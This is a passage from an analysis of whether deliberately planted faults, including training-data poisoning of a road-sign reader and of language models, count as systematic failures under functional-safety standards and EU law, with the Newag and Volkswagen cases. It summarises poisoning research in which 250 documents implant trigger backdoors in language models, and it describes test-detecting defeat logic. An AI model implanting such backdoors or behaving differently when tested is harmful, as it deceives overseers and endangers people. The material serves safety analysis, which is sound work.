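A model that has learned only what a stop sign looks like gets all 250 poisoned pictures wrong. A model that has also learned to answer "80 km/h" when the yellow square is present gets them right and does no worse on the other pictures, so training pushes the parameters toward this second behavior. This creates a backdoor triggered by the square. The car stops at ordinary stop signs but drives past any stop sign that carries a yellow square.

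Ordinary testing may not expose this, because test pictures often come from the same collection. If engineers set aside 10,000 pictures at random, about five will show the square. Those pictures also have the label "80 km/h", so the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose a city's road workers put yellow squares on stop signs to mark them for an inventory, and a labelling script mixes up two codes and records the whole batch as "80 km/h". The pictures, the labels and the trained model could be identical to the attacker's, and only the intention would differ, as with the forgotten test command.

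### How few poisoned examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, which used language models. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

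The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In these experiments, the number of poisoned documents determined whether the attack worked, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. The team found the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

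Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this by checking for the backdoor after the first training stage and after each of three later ones. In one hard test of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned and the trigger was a rare string at a random place in the prompt. The backdoor acted in 3.1% of attempts on average after the first stage and in 1.3% after the last.

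Neither study used a camera model, so the figure of 250 has not been established for road signs. But someone can plant a fault through a tiny share of the training data, which matters for classification because it affects which part of the supplier's work the fault belongs to.

### Whether training data belong to the design

IEC's definition requires that a modification, such as a change to the design or the manufacturing process, can remove the cause. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, copies the definition for AI systems but leaves out IEC's notes, including the one that gives human error as an example. The objection that sabotage isn't human error therefore has less support in TR 5469, although the report cites IEC 61508 as the definition's source.

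TR 5469 also gives a good reason to treat training data as design. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), whose text is identical to TR 5469, explains that selecting training data replaces formally specifying how the system should behave. It compares a model without its parameters to a software library or a compiler. By that comparison, the data correspond to source code, so a poisoned picture is equivalent to a malicious line of code.

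The guidance for cars supports the same conclusion. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives data sets a life cycle much like that of software, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) places data management after the safety requirements and alongside model development. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the focus of safety work shifts from the implementation to the data and tools.

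The argument against is that a supplier decides what goes into a specification, and nobody at the supplier decided that a stop sign with a yellow square means 80 km/h. The 250 pictures arrived among half a million others, like contaminated steel in a delivery to a factory. The comparison is even closer for language models, because developers collect much of the training text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. Such an attacker can work from outside the supplier without breaking into its computers.

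On this reading, training is a manufacturing process and the data are its raw material. TR 5469 gives this some support by suggesting that the training phase be analysed with process FMEA, which looks for failures in the steps of a process. But manufacturing usually means making copies, and a manufacturing fault may affect only some copies. The supplier trains the sign reader once and then copies the result, including any fault from training, into every car. Training is therefore better described as design, even though the supplier doesn't know everything its design contains.

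The poisoned model meets this part of the definition whether training counts as design or manufacture, because IEC's list includes both. The answer would be less clear if the model kept learning on the road after delivery, because poisoning it would then be an attack in service. TR 5469's example scheme allows learning in operation only for AI that has no effect on a safety function.

### A definite cause with variable results

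The saboteur's 32-bit value disables the shutdown function every time, but a yellow square might fool the sign reader on only 95 approaches out of 100 and not on the others because of rain, glare or the angle of the sign. This variation seems to conflict with the word "deterministic" in IEC's definition.

Most of the conflict disappears because, according to TR 5469, many AI systems are deterministic once trained, so the same picture always gives the same answer. The variation comes from the pictures, since no two approaches to a sign look exactly alike. An engineer who saves the misread picture can reproduce the error repeatedly. The engineer can also induce the failure by sticking yellow squares on signs at a test track, which simulates its cause as IEC's second note describes.

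Some models also use chance to produce their output. A language model often picks each word at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next. This resembles the planted code that leaves the valve open on 1 occasion in 50, and it raises the same disagreement about what "deterministic" means.

Variation in training is a harder problem, because chance also affects which model training produces. For the hard test described above, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports results from three training runs with the same share of poisoned data. After the first stage, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 0.0% to 8.7% across the runs, so poisoning the data doesn't guarantee a backdoor in the model.

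However, the same study repeated the whole training process with clean data, once for each model size, and the backdoor behavior never appeared in any test at any stage. This is good evidence that the poisoned data caused the behavior. A reader who takes "deterministic" to mean only that a failure has a definite cause can accept the behavior as a systematic failure.

A stricter reader could say that the cause is the finished parameters, since they determine the answer to a given picture. Written code is similar. A developer who decides to add a backdoor may not get it past the reviewers, but if it does get through, the finished program keeps the valve open every time the trigger has arrived. In both cases, chance affects how the fault gets into the product much more than it affects what the fault does afterwards.

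### Whether retraining removes the cause

A programmer can remove a backdoor from written code by deleting the lines that create it. The sign reader's backdoor is in its parameters, and the ones that link the yellow square to "80 km/h" may also help it read ordinary signs, so the obvious modification is to retrain the model.

If the supplier finds and removes the 250 pictures and trains a new model from scratch, the cause is gone. Replacing the camera but keeping the old model would leave the fault in place. This fits the definition well. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a subclause that groups retraining with renewed validation, approval and deployment, which is how engineers would treat any important change to a safety system.

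Retraining the sign reader to remove the fault is still a modification, even if it also changes the model in other ways. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against other risks, and that engineers can't test each effect separately. The retrained sign reader might ignore yellow squares but misread signs in snow. Changes to ordinary software can also introduce new faults, and they still count as modifications. However, the supplier has to repeat much of its testing after retraining, which makes this modification expensive.

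The objection is stronger when the supplier keeps the old model and only continues its training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this with a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German after a trigger. Right after poisoning, the trigger worked nearly every time. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the backdoor, but the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers say they can't yet explain the pattern.

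Continued training may therefore make a failure rarer without removing its cause. Retraining from scratch on the same poisoned data could be just as misleading, because the outcome varies between runs. If the new model happened not to learn the backdoor, the supplier would think it had solved the problem, but the poisoned pictures would still be in the collection and could affect the next version.

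TR 5469 also recommends removing parts of the network that are rarely active on clean pictures, as a defence against attacks during training. This is the closest equivalent to deleting unused code. It modifies the model's design, but it may miss a backdoor that shares parameters with normal behaviour.

The definition requires only that some modification can eliminate the cause, and retraining without the poisoned pictures does so. Other kinds of retraining may fail, and the supplier may not know which pictures to remove, just as an engineer may not know the trigger of the shutdown backdoor. These difficulties make a repair less likely but don't change the type of fault.

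### Malicious data in TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800

TR 5469 discusses poisoning in two places. The first, a clause on malicious inputs, describes "model poisoning" as injecting malicious data during training. The clause gives almost no advice on poisoning, noting only that protecting training and data collection is a known issue.

The same clause divides malicious inputs by what they do. Some break the software, for example by overflowing its memory, and for these TR 5469 refers readers to IEC 62443, ISO/IEC 27001 and other security standards. Others make a model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally, and for these it warns that following existing standards for non-AI systems is not enough. The yellow-square pictures fit the second description, so the reference to IEC 62443 is for a different problem. One note says that TR 5469 doesn't address how to control malevolent action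 arising from a cybersecurity threat, and another refers readers to a separate publication for threats specific to AI.

The other discussion, in a clause on protecting data and parameters, is more practical. It covers random and intentional disturbances together, with causes ranging from hardware failure to poisoning. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends a risk assessment for the data and a controlled record of where they came from, who had access to them, and how good they are. It also warns about training on another company's computers, where an attacker could design the poisoning to stay dormant while the model passes the supplier's tests. Light retraining on data that the supplier protects itself can help.

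TR 5469 therefore treats poisoning as both a security threat and a data fault, but does not state whether the resulting failure is systematic. Its guidance on fault models includes faults in training, validation and test data without distinguishing accidents from attacks, which slightly favours treating poisoning as a systematic fault. Security specialists can also claim poisoning as part of their field. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes it in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that takes account of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

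ISO/PAS 8800 is less explicit about malice. According to ISO, it addresses undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, and a trained model is one of those elements. The poisoned sign reader has no hardware fault, so if the document covers it at all, it must have a systematic error or an output insufficiency. Which one it has matters because ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 for malfunctions and on ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

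No heading in the contents of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions poisoning, attacks or security. Its introduction lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and TR 5469 among related publications, but not ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive security standard. A passage on malicious data could still appear under a more general heading, such as the one on safety analysis of data sets. But a carmaker's data team that follows the document's structure will check its images for gaps and errors, with no prompt to check for deliberate tampering. ISO has listed the document for revision since 10 February 2026, so this may change.

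### Software technology classes in the third edition

A car's sign reader comes under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A similar camera model used in a plant to stop a machine when a worker gets too close would come under IEC 61508, whose third edition deals with AI by sorting software into technology classes. The IEC draft of 2025 refers to TR 5469 for details.

| Class | Meaning in TR 5469 | Does the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 apply? |
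|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it | Yes |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that are | Yes, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods | Not to the software, though SILs can apply to the hardware that runs it |

The class depends partly on whether engineers can understand what the model has learned. If training produces a formula with three numbers, they can check each number, and TR 5469 would allow them to treat the result as class I. A poisoned number would then resemble the 145 in the field measured in bar. The camera model would probably be a deep neural network, which is more likely to be class II or III.

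Under the draft, the software in a class III model is outside IEC 61508 whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so there is little point in asking whether poisoning causes a systematic failure under that standard. For class II, much depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440. This series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has the same title as TR 5469 but will contain requirements as well as guidance. Its scope includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". This wording covers the effect of a poisoned data set on safety, but it doesn't mean the series will require measures to prevent poisoning.

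The people writing TS 22440 are well placed to settle the matter. According to ISO/IEC, AI specialists are working on it with the functional safety subcommittee, which is also responsible for IEC 61508. The series was still unfinished on 11 April 2026, when comments closed on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application. Until the requirements are available, suppliers of class II software can't know exactly what the third edition will require of their data.

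### Accidental and deliberate errors in one data process

According to TR 5469, wrong labels are among the main causes of errors in learning, so a supplier needs a process for finding them whether or not it fears sabotage. A process that lets in the attacker's 250 pictures would also let in the 250 from the faulty labelling script. The same data team can remove both, which is a strong practical reason to count poisoning as a systematic fault.

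The usual quality targets suit neither case, however. Suppose the supplier accepts a collection if no more than 0.1% of its labels are wrong. In 500,000 pictures, that allows 500 errors, twice as many as the attacker needs in this example. An inspector who checks 1,000 pictures at random would probably find none of the poisoned ones:

P(no poisoned picture in 1,000) ≈ (1 − 250/500,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

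If 250 wrong labels all connect a yellow square with "80 km/h", they teach the model a consistent rule, whereas 250 scattered over many kinds of sign don't, and may do little harm. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that collecting more clean data may not help much, at least for language models, because it reduces the percentage of bad examples but not their number.

The errors are dangerous because they share a pattern, and a faulty script can produce a pattern as easily as an attacker can. A supplier could look for both causes by having a second team label the pictures independently and checking whether the disagreements have anything in common. An attacker who knows about this check can try to avoid it, for example by choosing signs so dirty that both teams have to guess, whereas the script will make the same obvious mistake every time.

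## Who must prevent a planted fault and who answers for it

Using a second team to label pictures costs money, and so does having a second developer approve every change to the tank's shutdown software. If the supplier makes 200 changes a year and the second developer spends two hours on each, the approvals take 400 hours, about a quarter of a working year. How the supplier classifies planted faults affects who pays for those hours, who checks the work and, to a lesser extent, who is liable if the tank bursts.

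### Paying, assessing and being sued

If planted faults are systematic failures, the second approval is part of the work needed to support the SIL 3 claim. The supplier has to convince the safety assessor that it controls such faults, so it includes the 400 hours in the price and every customer pays a share.

If planted faults belong to the security standards, the second approval is part of conforming to IEC 62443-4-1, which a customer may or may not ask for. A plant owner who asks only for a SIL 3 certificate could receive software that one developer released alone. A competitor who skips the 400 hours can offer a lower price. If planted faults fall under neither set of standards, the supplier pays for the second approval only if it chooses to. If the safety and security teams share a hazard analysis, they have to agree on whose budget covers the second approval.

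The label can also decide a contract dispute. If the supplier promised only to conform to IEC 61508, the owner would have to show after the tank bursts that the supplier missed one of that standard's requirements. The supplier would reply that IEC 61508 leaves malicious acts to other documents.

The label matters much less to people injured in the accident. The EU's new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. A valve that stays open above 10 bar is defective whatever the developer intended. The manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink if someone else contributed to the harm, for instance by sending the 32-bit value. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It protects individuals, so the plant's owner can't use it to recover the cost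 of the tank.

### Liability as a reason for keeping the subjects apart

Ricque guessed that people kept safety and security apart in IEC 61508 partly because of liability, and Ladkin made a similar complaint in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*. Both were giving opinions. Ladkin also blames politics, driven largely by people who aren't experts in the subject, and suggests that companies selling vulnerable software don't seem willing to put in the effort to improve it. Ladkin thinks modern tools make that effort manageable.

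Suppliers could have a motive to prefer a recommendation to a requirement. If IEC 61508 required a second approval for each release, a supplier that made a release without one would have broken a standard it claimed to meet, and the owner's lawyer could cite the clause. A recommendation lets the supplier argue that it had good reasons to do something else.

But a binding rule can also protect a company. A supplier that already pays for two approvals could cite the rule in court to show that it did what the industry expects, and it would probably like its cheaper competitors to face the same cost. Liability could therefore lead some companies to oppose a binding rule and others to support one.

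In the foreword to one of its reports on machine safety, IEC (2019) disclaims responsibility for any damage that results from using its publications and says it doesn't attest conformity. Courts and regulators therefore have to look to the companies that build, sell and certify the equipment.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers accidental and malicious causes in the same list of requirements and makes the manufacturer responsible for all of them. It excludes cars and trains, and a shutdown system for a chemical tank may not count as machinery, but a packaging machine does. Suppose a packaging machine's control software stops the blades when a worker opens the guard, and a developer adds code that, from 1 March 2028 onwards, keeps them turning when the guard is opened.

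Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 deals with control systems, and several of its points could bear on the developer's code:

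| Point in 1.2.1 | Requirement | Does it cover the developer's code? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" | Only if the developer is a third party and the code an external influence |
| (b) | A fault in the hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation | Yes, on its ordinary meaning |
| (c) | Errors in the logic must not lead to a hazardous situation | Yes, if a deliberate change can be an error |
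| (e) | Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to a hazardous situation | No, because the developer isn't operating the machine |

The manufacturer is whoever makes the machine, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name. A company that buys control software from a subcontractor and sells the machine as its own therefore also answers for the subcontractor's developer. If a software company sells a safety program separately, the program can itself be a safety component, which gives the software company a manufacturer's duties.

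### Whether an employee is a third party

Neither the regulation's general definitions nor those in Annex III define "third party". In ordinary legal usage, it means someone outside the relationship in question. A company acts through its employees, so a developer on its payroll would usually be part of the manufacturer. Point (a) supports this reading because it lists malicious attempts among "external influences", and code that was in the machine when it left the factory is hard to call external.

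The opposite reading is also arguable, because a developer who sabotages the blades is acting against the employer's instructions, much as an intruder would. The regulation also aims to give people near the machine a high level of protection, and they need it no matter who employs the saboteur. The argument is stronger for a freelance contractor or the author of a downloaded library, since neither is the manufacturer's employee. For an ordinary employee, the first reading seems more natural.

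Section 1.1.9 doesn't specify who does the corrupting, so the answer matters less than it might. However, the word "corruption" suggests that a sound version existed first. The word fits if the developer altered a working guard function in the company's repository, but if the developer wrote the function with the harmful date already in it, there was never a sound version to protect. The duty to collect evidence concerns software installed on the machine, which also suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of later changes.

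Point (b) avoids both difficulties because it requires that a fault in the logic not lead to a hazardous situation, without mentioning motive or outsiders. This is close to the view that a planted fault is a systematic fault, but point (b) is legally binding.

Two limits in Annex III give the manufacturer little help with the blades. The requirements apply only to hazards that exist when people use the machine under foreseen conditions or in foreseeable abnormal situations, and opening the guard is ordinary use. The state of the art may also make some objectives unattainable, but requiring a second approval is well within it. The limits would help more if the manufacturer had taken every reasonable precaution and a skilled saboteur had still got through.

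### The start date and the 2026 amendment

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In January 2026, industry groups asked to delay part of it, citing concern that companies and authorities might interpret some requirements differently (CECIMO, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026).

An amendment in July 2026 concerned artificial intelligence and did not change section 1.1.9, section 1.2.1 or the start date. *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, reproduces the changes. It explains that industry groups had wanted to delay section 1.1.9 and point (f) of section 1.2.1, on logging, until 11 December 2027, when most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the start date.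 A paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same date for Northern Ireland, where the regulation also applies.

The amendment does affect learned components, because high-risk AI in machines, such as a vision system that detects people near the blades, will get its main technical requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the relevant requirements of the Act. One of those, in Article 15, lists training-data poisoning among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. A machine maker could therefore have a more explicit duty to address poisoned training data than malicious code.

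### EN 50742 and the return of the division

Annex III sets objectives, and standards supply the methods. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, is preparing EN 50742 to support the provisions on corruption. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the final draft had gone to national bodies for the last vote by 5 October 2026.

CENELEC's *prEN 50742* (2025), the earlier public draft, covers section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1. A note excludes the safety of control systems, which leaves point (b), on faults in the logic, to functional safety standards. The regulation joined security and functional safety, but the supporting standards separate them again, so each team could once more rely on the other to check the developer's code.

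Descriptions of the draft also differ in emphasis. The scope published by DIN includes "accidental and intentional (including malicious) corruption" without specifying who causes it. IBF Solutions says the standard aims to stop unauthorised external interference, but also lists development among the phases it covers.

Manufacturers can choose between two routes. On route A, they do their own threat analysis and give each safety function a level from SRSL0 to SRSL3, based on the machine's exposure, the attacker's abilities and the time available. SRSL0, the lowest level, is for completely isolated networks. The packaging machine could get that level if its owner never connects it to anything, but its blades would still keep turning after 1 March 2028.

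Route B uses IEC 62443, including Part 4-1, which requires the development environment to be protected. An assessor on this route at least has an opportunity to ask who can change the guard function. The standard treats the routes as equivalent, but route B seems better against a planted fault.

Test bodies have already begun to prepare. DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), principles from test bodies of Germany's statutory accident insurers, list what a manufacturer must submit, including a working sample, a risk assessment, every internal and external interface, every software component with its version, and a threat analysis based on the draft standard. These would help an examiner spot an undocumented service port. The list doesn't include a record of who wrote or approved the safety software, so a date trigger hidden in the guard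 function could pass unnoticed.

The Commission's official guide might clarify the question of employees. The Commission's expert group endorsed a first chapter on these provisions on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. However, the official guide isn't legally binding, and the chapter covers the same points (a) and (f) as the draft standard.

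### IEC 62061 keeps security in another document

IEC 62061 separates safety work from security work more sharply than the law does, leaving security measures for machine controls to IEC TR 63074. The consolidated edition, IEC (2026), still has a subclause that refers to security requirements. It also requires some independence in checking software, so a colleague who verifies the guard function might find the planted date, but would be looking for mistakes rather than deliberate faults.

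IEC TR 63074 gives guidance on applying IEC 62443 to machine safety controls. In it, IEC acknowledges that security threats may be "internal or external" and defines an attack as an assault that derives from an intelligent threat. A hostile developer fits both descriptions. The report also gives an example of how information should pass between the device supplier, the machine's manufacturer and its user. That exchange would be a sensible place to record who can release the software, but a technical report can't require this. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *Prepare for the EU Machinery Regulation* recommends the 2023 technical specification with the same number as the best starting point for complying with the regulation.

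A manufacturer can conform to IEC 62061 without following IEC TR 63074, but to sell the packaging machine in the EU, it must declare that the machine meets every applicable requirement, including the security requirements in Annex III. The person who signs that declaration needs confirmation from both the safety and security teams, even if they work to different standards.

### Cars and connected products

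UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to show an approval authority, or a technical service acting for that authority, that its cybersecurity management system covers development, production and the period after production. The carmaker must also show how it manages risks from its suppliers. The regulation therefore covers faults planted before sale, at least in principle. Because the carmaker has to demonstrate compliance, it will normally use contracts to pass the work on to the brake supplier.

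The regulation's list of threats includes leftovers from development, such as debug ports and developer passwords, that could give an attacker access. This more naturally describes carelessness, such as a test command forgotten in the brake software, than a backdoor that a developer deliberately hid, although the backdoor would be just as useful to an attacker.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies more broadly, to "products with digital elements", which IBF Solutions explains means hardware or software, including components sold separately. The tank's networked controller would probably qualify, but cars under the EU's type-approval rules are exempt. Manufacturers must design, develop and produce covered products with cybersecurity that suits the risks. Duties to report vulnerabilities began in September 2026 and the remaining obligations follow in December 2027, according to Telecompaper's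 *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*.

The Act also forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The saboteur knows about the backdoor, but the manager who signs the declaration doesn't, and it isn't obvious whether one hostile employee's knowledge counts as the company's. The general duty to develop the product securely is easier to apply, because an authority can check whether one person could release code alone and doesn't have to prove what anybody knew. For most products, the manufacturer can carry out the assessment itself, so the authority might not check until something has gone wrong.

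### The Newag trains

These duties assume that the manufacturer wants to find the fault. Security researchers alleged that the Polish train manufacturer Newag had planted one itself. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, serviced Newag's Impuls trains for the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. Afterwards the trains would not move, although their computers reported that they were ready. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security specialists, to find out why.

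The researchers extracted the software from the trains' computers, compared trains that ran with trains that didn't, and reverse-engineered the machine code. In December 2023 they reported at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg, that some trains locked themselves after standing for at least ten days at the coordinates of particular workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. Pressing a certain sequence of controls in the cab released the lock in some trains.

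In another train, the researchers found code that reported a compressor failure under this condition:

day ≥ 21 and month ≥ 11 and year ≥ 2021

Read literally, the condition is true only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, which is 21 days a year. A mechanic who tested the train in January would find nothing wrong with it. A planted fault like this can also look like worn equipment, because a mechanic who sees a reported compressor failure will naturally examine the compressor.

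Newag denied putting any such locks in its software. It called the allegations slander by competitors, suggested that others might have tampered with the trains, and warned that unauthorised changes to train software endanger traffic. The researchers replied that they hadn't altered the code. Newag sued SPS and the researchers, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition. Prosecutors in Kraków opened an investigation, and Poland's competition authority looked into the matter. At the end of 2024, the lawsuit was pending and no court had found that Newag inserted the locks.

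The researchers worked for a company with a commercial interest in the result, but they published enough technical detail for others to examine their findings. Examining the machine can more easily establish what the code does than who ordered it. The authorities acted under criminal and competition law, and the dispute between the companies concerned copyright and fair trading. Functional safety standards played little part, presumably because a train that cannot leave a workshop endangers nobody directly, although the same method could disable a brake.

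### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen admitted installing software to cheat emissions tests. The case concerned pollution rather than functional safety, since the brakes and steering worked normally. In diesel cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year, the software used signals such as steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise an official test. It switched on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

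The trigger was the reverse of the tank's, because the cars performed badly except during the test. A supplier could do the same with a safety function by making the valve close only when the inputs resemble those on a test bench. Thousands of successful bench tests would then be no evidence that the valve would close in the plant.

Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. The California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed up on the results, and Volkswagen eventually admitted the cause. In September 2015, the EPA issued a notice of violation under the Clean Air Act, which prohibits "defeat devices" that weaken emission controls in normal use.

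In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. US courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison. In 2018 German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion for supervision failures in its engine development department, and in May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

The German fine is the most useful comparison for a company whose developer plants a fault without its knowledge. Prosecutors based the fine on inadequate supervision, so they didn't have to treat the whole company as having written the software. The supplier of the shutdown function could similarly be asked why one person could release this code alone, even if the supplier was the saboteur's victim.

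In both cases, outsiders found the behaviour by examining the finished product under conditions the manufacturer hadn't chosen. Neither discovery came from an audit of how the company developed its software.

### What the safety case should state

The supplier of the shutdown function has to write something in its safety case whichever view it takes. The four views lead to different statements, supported by different people:

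| View | Statement about planted faults | Evidence | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are systematic faults | The SIL 3 claim includes sabotage by the supplier's staff | Checks that don't rely on the author's word, such as independent tracing, a second approval and a rebuild from reviewed source | The supplier's safety manager and the safety assessor |
| They belong to security standards | The SIL 3 claim assumes that nobody planted a fault | A security assessment that names this product, its version and its development site | The safety assessor for the claim and the security assessor for the assumption |
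| They fall between the standards | Neither certificate covers an authorised developer who plants a fault | A list of people who can release the software alone, with the measures that limit them | A named manager at the supplier, with the plant owner accepting the remaining risk |
| Hazard analysis should ignore motive | The valve may stay open because of wear, mistakes or sabotage | Measures for each cause, including any that work regardless of cause, such as a relief valve | Both assessors, on one argument |

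The first statement is the most ambitious. The supplier can show that it carried out the checks but not how often they catch a saboteur, so the safety case shouldn't present the SIL 3 figure as a measured probability of sabotage. The second is easier to defend, provided the supplier writes the assumption down so that the plant owner doesn't believe SIL 3 covers everything.

For the tank, a usable entry might read: "The failure figure assumes that nobody inserted a fault on purpose. Two people approved each change in this release, and a third rebuilt the release from the reviewed source. We have not assessed the compiler for sabotage." A plant owner could then, for example, ask about the compiler or fit a relief valve from another company.

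Such an entry doesn't protect the owner if the supplier's management ordered the backdoor, because the same management would approve the entry. The owner then needs evidence outside the supplier's control, such as tests of the installed system using dates and messages that an outside engineer has chosen.
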